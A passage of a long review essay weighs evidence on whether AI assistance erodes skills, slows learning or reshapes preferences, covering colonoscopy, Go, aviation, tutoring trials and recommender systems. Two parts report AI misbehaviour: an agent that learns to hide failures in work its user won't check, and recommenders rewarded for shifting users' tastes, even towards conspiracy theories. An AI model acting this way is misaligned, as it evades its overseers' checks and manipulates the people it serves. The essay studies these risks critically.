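An odds ratio below 1 means detection became less likely. The two intervals overlap, so a modest loss is compatible with both studies. In Norway, a true fall from 28% to about 23% would be at the edge of the interval. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, which might be the ones a slightly less careful doctor misses. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change.

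There are good reasons to doubt that AI alone caused the fall in Poland, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Budzyń and colleagues list several themselves. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, so the doctors may have been more rushed, or their patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres with the best rates at the start fell furthest, as they would if some of their early success had been luck. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell by only 2.9 percentage points, which could be chance.

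However, the later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so the rate should, if anything, have risen. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

Even if AI was responsible, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten how to find polyps. They averaged more than 27 years' experience, and after the AI arrived they still did almost half of their examinations without it. Nothing in the research on skill decay suggests that such a well-practised skill would fade in three months under those conditions. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when detection software was on. A doctor who is used to waiting for a marker may search less thoroughly when the software is off.

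If the problem is a habit of this kind, it should go away once the doctor has worked without the software for a while. Pedersen and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why they found no loss. Another possible reason is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study in which Okumura and colleagues observed doctors for three years after similar software was introduced. The doctors' detection without AI didn't decline, and those who were already good at it continued to improve. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls it "a reassuring signal". But doctors can improve for many reasons over three years, and that improvement could hide a loss caused by the software.

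### Memory, calculators and Go

The best-known claim that technology weakens the mind is probably the "Google effect" on memory, from *Google Effects on Memory* (2011) by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. In one experiment, people typed trivia statements into a computer and later remembered fewer of the statements if they believed the computer had saved them. In another, people who had just faced hard trivia questions were slower to name the colour of computer-related words, as though the questions had made them think of looking up the answer.

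Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the coloured-word experiment for a large replication project in 2018 and didn't find the effect. They didn't repeat the experiment on saved statements, which is the one about forgetting, though critics sometimes cite their result as disproving the Google effect. Later studies by other psychologists suggest that people remember saved information less well, provided they trust the computer to keep it.

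Neither experiment tested whether people's memories get worse in general. A woman who doesn't memorise her hotel's address because it is in her phone could presumably still learn an address if she had to. Storing it may even help her remember other things. In *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015), Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone had people study one computer file and then another. People remembered more of the second file if they had been able to save the first before moving on, apparently because they no longer had to keep its contents in mind. The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable. The result fits the view of those who defend cognitive offloading because it lets people put their effort into something else.

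A similar worry about calculators turned out to be mostly unfounded, at least in schools. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies in 1986 and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally did as well or better at pencil-and-paper arithmetic, although fourth graders did worse. Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies in 2003 and found that calculators didn't hold back pupils' skills, even when pupils were tested without them. But these pupils were still learning, and their teachers kept making them practise by hand, so the studies don't show how well an adult can do long division after twenty years of not needing to.

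Professional players of the board game Go got better after machines surpassed them. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human play rose after strong AI appeared, and players made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position.

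Some of the improvement may be imitation. Players who copy a program's favourite openings will score well when a similar program judges their moves, though the program's advice is good, since it beats every human. The more important limitation is that Go professionals didn't delegate. They studied with AI and then played their matches alone, against opponents who exploited their mistakes. Their experience is strong evidence that people can work with a superior machine for years without losing skill, but only if they keep doing the task. A traveller could do the same by planning her own trip and then asking the assistant what she missed. She can't do this if the assistant books the trip before she has thought about it.

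### The irony of automation

Go players have a reason to stay in practice, because no machine will play their matches for them. But in a cockpit or a power station, the machine does the work and a person stands by in case it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with this arrangement in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is largely rare and difficult emergencies that call for more skill than routine work does. But operators acquire and keep that skill by doing the routine work, which the machine has taken over. They also know less about the state of the system when they have to step in, because they weren't running it.

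The usual example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, though its crew may never have had the skill they are said to have lost. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, the automatic system detected faulty airspeed readings and handed control to the crew, who stalled the aircraft. Casner and colleagues' pilots got into similar trouble when their airspeed readings failed. But the accident report on flight 447 lists the lack of any training in flying by hand at high altitude as one of the causes. If the crew never learned to do this, the crash is a better example of an airline not expecting its pilots to need a skill than of a skill fading from disuse.

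Bainbridge's argument also allows that automation can still make a system safer overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autopilot hands over control in an emergency once in 1,000 flights, and that pilots who are in good practice mishandle 10% of these emergencies. That makes one accident in 10,000 flights. A better autopilot hands over once in 10,000 flights, but its pilots are so out of practice that they mishandle 60% of emergencies. That makes 0.6 accidents in 10,000 flights, even though the pilots are six times as likely to fail. If the better autopilot had only halved the number of emergencies, to one in 2,000 flights, there would be three accidents in 10,000 flights. Whether automation makes the system safer depends on whether it reduces the number of emergencies by a larger factor than it raises the share that people mishandle.

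In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the irony to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer." Companies and regulators rely on users to approve what agents do. But an agent may take dozens of steps, faster than anyone can follow, and interrupt the user for permission so often that she gets tired and starts to approve without reading. Meanwhile, she does less of the underlying work herself, so she has fewer occasions to look for evidence or weigh alternatives, and her knowledge of the task declines. This leaves her poorly prepared to notice a serious error.

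They add that, as with unchecked bookings, careless approvals can train an agent to produce work that is easy to approve. An agent that can predict which work its user won't inspect could also confine its failures to that work. Pilots don't face this problem, since an autopilot doesn't adapt to get past a particular pilot's checks.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is still unfolding. This is a fair point about how demanding it is to supervise an agent, but it doesn't show that people lose skill by doing it. Their evidence for skill loss comes from research into older kinds of automation, programmers' accounts of their own experience, and a study that found weaker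 brain connectivity in people who used a chatbot to write essays. None of this compares the same people before and after a year of supervising agents.

Their slogan is also stronger than the evidence from the cockpit, where the pilots who followed the flight most closely made the fewest errors. Oversight probably does little harm when the overseer thinks through the task as the machine does it, but a lot when she only clicks "approve". Staying that engaged is hard when the machine is nearly always right. It is harder still with an anticipatory assistant, because a pilot knows where her flight is going, while a traveller may first learn of her trip when the assistant asks her to confirm it.

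### If the tool is always there

The skills most at risk are the ones Bainbridge's operators need, such as keeping track of a complicated plan, noticing that something is wrong and working out why. People who have only recently learned such skills can lose much of them within months. Nobody knows how quickly people with decades of experience lose them, because none of the studies of pilots, drivers and doctors had a comparison group that kept working without the tool. Well-practised physical skills last longest. Doctors' attention may slip within weeks, if Budzyń and colleagues are right, but it may also come back.

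Many of these losses would be harmless if people never had to work without the tool. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he used to worry that younger surgeons, who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery, wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the newer techniques can deal with many of the complications too. His example depends on surgeons having found ways to handle the tools' failures with the same tools. It also concerns people who still operate every day and have exchanged one skill for another, unlike someone whose assistant does the whole job.

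Losing a skill can also matter while the tool is in use. The Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before it was introduced. If AI caused the entire fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, patients would have been better off if it had never been introduced, even those examined with it. But the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be chance, and if busier clinics or different patients pushed all the rates down, the AI was helping. Twenty earlier randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that doctors in those trials searched less carefully on their days without AI, which would have made the gain look larger than it was.

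The woman planning her trips can forget which website has the cheapest trains without much harm, but losing the ability to judge the assistant's plans would be more serious, especially if she couldn't get it back quickly. In the earlier research Tatel reviewed, soldiers who had gone without practice at tasks such as operating a tank's gun often didn't recover the skill through simple refresher exercises. Trip planning may be easier to relearn, because a traveller who misses a connection learns how long it takes to cross an airport, while a gunner learns little about gunnery from ordinary life between exercises.

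## Whether assisted people learn less

The woman's teenage son has not yet learned to plan, and the risk is that he never will. Researchers can study this more easily than a slow decline in experts' skills. They have two groups practise a task, one with AI and one without, then compare how both score without it. The results conflict. Some learners who had used AI did worse than those who had no help, some did about the same, and some did clearly better.

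### Why effort helps people learn

People usually remember something better if they practise recalling it than if they reread it. In a 2006 experiment, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage, then either reread it or write down what they could remember. Five minutes later, the rereaders recalled more of the passage than the other students (81% against 75%), but a week later they recalled less (42% against 56%).

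The psychologist Robert Bjork calls obstacles of this kind "desirable difficulties" because they make practice go worse but leave people knowing more afterwards. Mistakes can have the same effect, as when a traveller misses a connection and works out why. In a teaching method called productive failure, students try a problem before being shown how to solve it. *DIY productive failure*, a study of a large undergraduate biology course, found very few comparisons between this method and the best alternatives, such as classes that already mix practice and help.

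A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it. Hamsa Bastani, a professor at the Wharton School who studies AI tutoring, told Knowledge at Wharton that productive struggle means working on tasks that are "challenging but achievable". Someone who has stared at a railway timetable for an hour without understanding its symbols is wasting his time, and a chatbot that explains the symbols would help him learn. But the same chatbot will also plan the whole journey if he asks, which removes the useful difficulty of planning it himself.

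When people work with assistance, good results can hide poor learning. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is what remains later. The rereaders performed better but learned less. AI can make the gap between performance and learning much wider, since a student who understands nothing can hand in a perfect answer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage data from AI products cover enormous numbers of people but mostly record how they use abilities they already have, not whether they are gaining new ones.

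### Ten minutes of help

Even brief help can affect how people work afterwards. Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and getting harder. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. It answered only when they wrote to it, but the researchers had given it every solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right one at once. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same three final problems alone. People could skip any problem. They knew that wrong answers carried no penalty and that their pay didn't depend on their score, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

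The second experiment repeated the first with a short test beforehand and 11 assisted problems. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and gave people help with five of them. Each experiment took about 15 minutes in all. On the last three questions, which nobody had help with, the groups compared as follows:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group | Effect on solving, in standard deviations |
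|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | −0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with GPT-5 could meet that bar without knowing any fractions. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more weak students remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, everyone took the selection test without help. The control group also had a sidebar of worked solutions, so both groups lost an aid before the final problems. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

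Extra skipping makes up about half of the gap in each experiment, and extra wrong answers make up the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who have watched AI finish a task in seconds find their own work slow by comparison, and that people who never work alone don't discover what they can do. They didn't test either idea. A simpler explanation for the wrong answers is that the control group was in better practice, having just done a dozen fractions by hand. Practice doesn't explain the skipping as well, though people might skip less if a good score earned them something.

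In the second experiment, people's results varied with how they said they had used GPT-5:

| Main use of GPT-5 | Share of the AI group | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Getting hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| None | 12% | 89% | 7% |

The people who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, so the loss was concentrated among those who asked for answers. But people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. Those who ignored GPT-5 (bottom row) had the same practice as the control group but solved 12 percentage points more of the problems, presumably because they were more motivated or better at fractions. Those who asked for answers could have been less motivated or worse at fractions. All the groups had scored about the same on the test beforehand, but it had only three easy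 problems and may not have revealed such differences.

Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI, so they can't say whether the effect would last until the next day. They worry that the effect could build up over months of daily use, but experiments lasting a quarter of an hour can't show that. Most adults also learned fractions at school, so the experiments are a better measure of practice and willingness to try than of learning something new.

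### Better practice, worse exams

Teenagers learning mathematics are a closer match for the woman's son. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions in which a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had practised.

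Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others had either a plain GPT-4 chatbot or a guarded tutor built on the same model. The guarded tutor's prompt included teachers' solutions, common student mistakes, and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. Both versions responded only when students asked.

| Practised with | Average practice score | Average exam score |
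|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded tutor | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores unchanged, so a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have overestimated how much students learned. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly warns against treating the guarded tutor's result as a gain in learning, since the safeguards only prevented a loss.

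The students also misjudged the effect on their learning. Those with the guarded tutor thought they had done better on the exam, and those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, so they had little reason to change how they studied.

Bastani and colleagues considered whether the chatbot had taught students wrong methods. It answered correctly only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it the students' most common question, "What is the answer?" But using it did not lower students' exam scores significantly more on problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning. The researchers concluded that the main problem was students using the chatbot as a crutch. If so, today's far more accurate models wouldn't remove the harm, and would make copying more rewarding. The practice scores also counted towards students' grades, which gave them a good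 reason to copy.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior programmers 35 minutes to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once, and build two features with it. Some had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI averaged 50%, against 67% for those who hadn't, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI users had finished building the features only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

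The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill that people need when they check an AI's work. According to Anthropic, which published a summary of the study, the programmers without AI had run into more errors and probably learned from fixing them. From screen recordings, the researchers sorted the AI users into six groups:

| What they did with the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
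|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and their members chose what to do, so the table can't show that asking about concepts causes people to learn. But the seven who asked AI only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI, so using it needn't lead to a low score. They still met plenty of errors, which they fixed themselves. The group that relied on AI to fix errors was the slowest and had the lowest scores.

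### The essay-writing study

The most publicised study is much weaker evidence. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT users showed the weakest neural connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering what was in them. The researchers coined the term "cognitive debt" for this reduced engagement, and reported that some of it remained when ChatGPT users later wrote unaided.

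The last claim is the important one, but it depends on only nine people. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that 18 participants took part in the final session, and half of them were switching from ChatGPT to writing alone. That group is too small to establish a lasting effect, especially as people who return for an extra session may differ from those who don't.

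The brain measurements are also hard to interpret. As expected, people's brains do less while ChatGPT writes, just as the hippocampus does less when someone follows directions. Connectivity can fall because a person is putting in less effort or because the task has changed, and neither shows how much she has learned. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in a comment on the study that some of its results should be interpreted more conservatively. The finding that ChatGPT users remembered their essays poorly is easier to believe, but people rarely remember a text they didn't compose, and forgetting one essay doesn't make anyone a worse writer.

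### Trials in which AI raised learning

Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and his colleagues built an AI tutor and compared it with classroom teaching. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), 194 students learned one topic from the tutor and another in a class where they solved problems together and got feedback from experienced instructors. The preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, reports that they learned more than twice as much from the tutor, and in less time.

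Kestin designed the tutor to make students work. KQED reports that it encouraged them to try a problem before it revealed the answer, and that he gave it the same feedback notes he planned to use in class. The trial therefore compared two ways of practising with help, and did not test whether students learn less when they hand the work over. It covered two lessons and measured learning immediately afterwards, so the advantage might have been smaller over a longer course.

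Ordinary chatbots, which make no such demands, have also helped students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the laboratories allowed AI, and about 70% of the students in those used it. Everyone then took a test without help. The students allowed AI scored 7 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56%. On an unannounced test a week later, they were still 4 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, and the essays they wrote that day without AI earned somewhat better marks.

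The benefit may be smaller than this. The difference after a week could be due to chance. More of the students who were allowed AI broke the rules on the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it reduces the immediate gain to 0.15 standard deviations. But nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, and there was no sign of harm, even though the students could have had ChatGPT write the whole essay.

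Conversation logs show that 61% of the AI users only worked with the AI, mainly by asking for explanations, while 27% also had it do some of the work. The remaining users included about six students who had it do the work for them. These students handed in much better essays than students without AI, by 1.5 standard deviations, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than anyone else's. A group this small can't prove much, though the pattern resembles the one in the Turkish school.

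Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 earlier trials that compared students who had AI with students who didn't, and tested both groups without it. AI raised scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.29. This is the most useful pooled estimate of learning because it excludes work people did with AI, but it may still be too favourable. The largest gains came from fairly small trials, such as one with 95 construction engineering students and another with 187 dental students, and researchers are less likely to publish small trials that find no effect. Among the four largest trials, two found gains of about a quarter of a standard deviation, one found almost no effect, and the fourth was the Turkish trial. The average also covers only students, so it leaves out Liu and colleagues' online participants and Shen and Tamkin's programmers, who did worse after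 using AI.

Other reviews answer slightly different questions. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found that AI's effects didn't vary significantly with the length of a course of study or the type of test. But the type of test doesn't show whether students could use AI while taking it. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four studies of surgical training, with 268 participants, and found with low certainty that AI tutoring led to slightly better technique than expert teaching. Like Kestin's trial, it shows that AI can teach well, but people may still learn little when they use AI to finish a job.

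### Time saved and time spent learning

Contractor and Reyes gave every student 35 minutes, and most used all of it. Students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. At home, a student who finishes early can stop. This difference may be the main reason to doubt that the gains at Middlebury would carry over to ordinary homework. Contractor and Reyes don't claim that wider use of AI will increase learning.

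Students seem to spend less time learning from problems that they can easily hand to a chatbot. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed 3.2 million learning interactions over ten years on ALEKS, a mathematics platform made by their employer, McGraw Hill. They compared word problems, which a student can easily paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder to hand over. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent learning from the word problems fell by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students, with no detectable change among fifth graders. Students also did worse on later supervised questions that tested what they had retained, according to *PAUSE*.

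AI is the most likely explanation, because any other cause would have to affect word problems more than graphs, and older students more than younger ones. But the evidence does not come from a randomised trial, and much else has changed in schools since 2022.

AI could help students learn faster and still leave them knowing less if they spend even modestly less time studying. At Middlebury, students without AI improved by about 26 percentage points over the session, and access to AI added about 7, so students with access learned about 28% more per minute. Suppose a student at home learns 28% faster with AI but spends 27% less time studying. If learning is proportional to time, the student would learn about 93% as much as without AI (1.28 × 0.73 ≈ 0.93). The exact result means little, because the two figures come from different students and subjects, and learning is rarely proportional to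 time.

A study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, which Contractor and Reyes cite, supports this. AI users who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI did equally well on exams.

### Longer trials

Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Contractor and Reyes each gave people AI for a single session, but other teams have followed learners for weeks or months. Google's LearnLM team assigned 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone either to continue as usual or to use Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini, in half of their weekly lessons. After eight weeks, pupils in the classes that used it scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test without AI than pupils in the other classes. The analysis covered 1,423 pupils, which makes the trial one of the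 strongest pieces of evidence that AI can raise learning. However, the pupils who used Guided Learning still had half their lessons without it, and teachers were in charge, so their experience was very different from that of a child using a chatbot alone at home.

*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for the GRE, an exam for graduate-school applicants, over two months in summer 2026. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. The AI tutors talked to students, planned lessons and made up problems, so they gave students work to do rather than simply doing it for them.

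By contrast, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) covers only immediate success, which its authors acknowledge is a partial view of learning. They tested an AI tutor in British classrooms on Eedi, an online mathematics platform. According to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, the trial had 165 students aged 13 to 15, and a human tutor checked each AI reply and could edit it before the student saw it. Good results under that supervision don't show how well the students would have learned from the AI alone.

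### Answers, hints and first attempts

The clearest difference between the harmful and helpful trials is whether the learner did the thinking. Comparing people who chose different ways of using AI can't show whether this affects learning, because keen learners may choose better ways. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that avoided the problem by steering randomly chosen learners towards a particular way of using the same tool. In four of them, these learners later scored higher than people who used the AI freely. The gains were 0.18 standard deviations for the Turkish school's guarded tutor, 0.13 to 0.14 for a requirement to take notes, 0.22 for written guidance and 0.78 for a structured sequence of prompts. In Turkey, the gain only brought students back level with classmates who had no AI.

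Steering students didn't improve their learning in the other two studies. Beginners on a programming course in Munich learned no more from a tutor with built-in support than from ordinary ChatGPT. At the University of Nottingham, written advice on how to learn with ChatGPT led students of Esperanto to paste in fewer questions, but didn't improve their exam scores. Just discouraging people from copying may do little unless they put their effort into something more useful.

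It is less clear whether learners need to try a problem before getting help. Kestin's tutor had students try first, but he didn't compare it with a version without this step. In a Berlin experiment with 334 university students, those who could use a tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only a textbook. Those who had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor scored only 0.13 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. This counts against always making people work alone before they use AI, although reading a chapter isn't the same as attempting a problem, and the delay left less time for questions. The two programmers who let AI write the code and asked questions afterwards also did very well. People may be able to do the necessary thinking after seeing an answer, but they often don't bother.

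Experience may help people learn from an assistant's work. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues, in which senior patent lawyers did better unassisted work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones didn't. A lawyer who has written hundreds of patents can compare the AI's draft with what she would have written and learn from the difference. Similarly, the woman who books a trip may pick up a useful trick from her assistant's itinerary that her less experienced son would miss.

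Learners might also work harder if they know they won't always have the AI. Liu and colleagues removed it without warning, whereas the Middlebury students knew a test was coming and earned a lottery ticket for each correct answer. But Shen and Tamkin's programmers also expected a quiz, and the Turkish students knew they would take an exam. Both groups had a competing reason to let the AI do the work, since the researchers encouraged the programmers to work as quickly as possible and the students' practice counted towards their grades. A warning probably does little good when people also get rewards for the assisted work. None of these trials tested whether learners do better if the AI gradually reduces its help, as good teachers often do.

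### Tips that arrived unasked

Almost all the AI in these trials waited for a request or taught a lesson that someone had already decided to take. The best exception is a three-month experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani with more than 200 students in chess clubs. One group received automatic tips at important moments in their practice games. The other received the same tips and could also request more help, including the best next move. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who got only automatic tips improved by 64%, while those who could also request help improved by 30%. The difference persisted when the researchers retested them weeks after training ended.

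The students who could ask for the best move did so sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking every three or four moves. They knew this was a mistake. One said that "using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Strong players also asked too often, and people who played for enjoyment controlled themselves only somewhat better. Many said the option made practice less enjoyable, whereas the Middlebury students enjoyed their work more with AI.

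In this experiment, unrequested help harmed learning less than requested help, apparently because the system limited how much help it gave and left students to choose most of their moves. There was no group without AI, so the trial can't show whether the automatic tips were better than no help. It does count against any simple claim that unrequested help is worse for learning.

A booking assistant is different because it provides a finished plan rather than a tip. The chess students also knew what they were trying to do and wanted to get better at it. The boy whose assistant arranges his weekend isn't trying to learn anything, and may not have noticed that there was a trip to plan. No trial has tested whether young people who grow up with such help learn to plan for themselves.

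## Whether prediction changes what people want

A platform may change which trips a woman wants, even if she keeps all her planning skill. If it predicts that she will choose a beach, it shows her beaches, and seeing so many may make her fonder of them. When she then picks one, the platform records a correct prediction, just as it would if it had only guessed her preference and not changed it.

### The loop in numbers

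Let x be the chance that she would pick a beach over a city if she chose freely, and let s be the share of beaches among the trips the platform shows her. Suppose that each round of browsing moves her taste a fraction a of the way towards what she has seen:

new x = x + a(s − x).

She starts at 0.55 and a friend starts at 0.45, with a = 0.2. The platform shows each of them only the kind of trip she is more likely to choose, so s = 1 for the woman and s = 0 for her friend. After one round, the woman is at 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.64.

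| Round | Woman's chance of picking a beach | Friend's chance of picking a beach | Chance that the platform predicts either correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 1 | 64% | 36% | 64% |
| 2 | 71% | 29% | 71% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| 4 | 82% | 18% | 82% |

Two people who start with nearly the same taste end up with very different tastes. The platform's predictions become much more accurate, although it has gained no new information about either person.

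The result assumes that the platform exaggerates her taste and that people grow to like what they see. If the platform showed her beaches 55% of the time, s would equal x and her taste would not change. If repetition bores her, a is negative. When a is −0.2, a round of nothing but beaches lowers x to 0.46, the platform switches to cities, and a round of nothing but cities raises x to about 0.55. Only evidence from people can show the sign and size of a.

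### Rewards that reach into the future

The platform in this example changes people as a side effect. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a system would have an incentive to change them. If engineers judge a recommender by how well it predicts clicks, it can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for an algorithm changing the data it will later receive. Such a shift can be harmless or even intended, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

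Changing someone usually has a cost at first, because the system has to show her things she doesn't yet like. Let c be that cost, g the gain in every later round, and H the number of rounds that count towards the system's reward. Changing her pays when

(H − 1)g > c.

If only the next click counts, H is 1 and the left side is zero, so the system has no reason to accept a loss now for a gain later. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each further one at +100. With c and g both at 100, converting Bob produces a net gain as soon as the system counts three rounds. Bob ends up satisfied, so his ratings would reveal nothing wrong. Carroll, Foote and colleagues also prove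 a more general result for simple models in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the original one. If the changed person brings a higher average reward in the long run, a system that adds up rewards as they come will change him, provided its horizon is long enough.

However, short horizons are not a reliable safeguard. Clickbait gets the next click but damages users' trust in the platform, so a system that optimizes only one round ahead chooses it, while one that optimizes further ahead may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The platform in the table above also optimized only one round ahead.

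A system may learn to act for later gains even when engineers reward it only for immediate results. Krueger and colleagues built a small test in which a learner could give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round. When rewarded only for the current round, standard learners almost never did this. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. The learners then often gave up the half point, because those that had done so earlier were scoring well when the researchers chose which to copy. A company that tries several versions of a feed and keeps the one with the best monthly figures might unintentionally select for the same behaviour.

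On a simulated news site, this kind of selection produced a recommender that learned to predict clicks sooner and more accurately. It also changed the simulated readers' interests faster and further, and drove readers away until usually only one type was left. A platform's accuracy can therefore rise because the people it predicts badly have left, even if nobody's taste has changed. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused, largely fixed the problem in the small tests but not on the news site.

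It is hard to rewrite the reward so that it prevents unwanted influence. Suppose the system serves only the preferences Bob had when it first learned them. That protects him if he started as a sceptic, but if he was already a believer, the system will pull him back whenever he begins to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which version of a person's preferences to serve. Each rule either encouraged influence the person might not want or was so cautious that the system often did best by doing nothing.

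All these results come from theory or simulation. Bob's scores are invented, and Krueger and colleagues programmed their simulated readers to grow more interested in whatever topic the site put first. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) also used simulated users, and found that a penalty could keep recommenders closer to shifts it defined as safe. In *You Must Become an Algorithmic Problem*, Marichal (2025) argues that something similar is already happening to real people. He reasons that predictable consumers give advertisers a better return, so where models can't predict people, people will learn to behave as the models expect. He identifies a motive but doesn't measure any change in behaviour.

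### Suggestions in mid-sentence

Autocomplete is the closest experimental test of anticipation, because the text appears before the writer asks for it. The test is imperfect because the assistants in these experiments worked from the words on the page and had not learned the writer's habits, and in the studies of opinion the researchers had deliberately slanted the assistants' suggestions.

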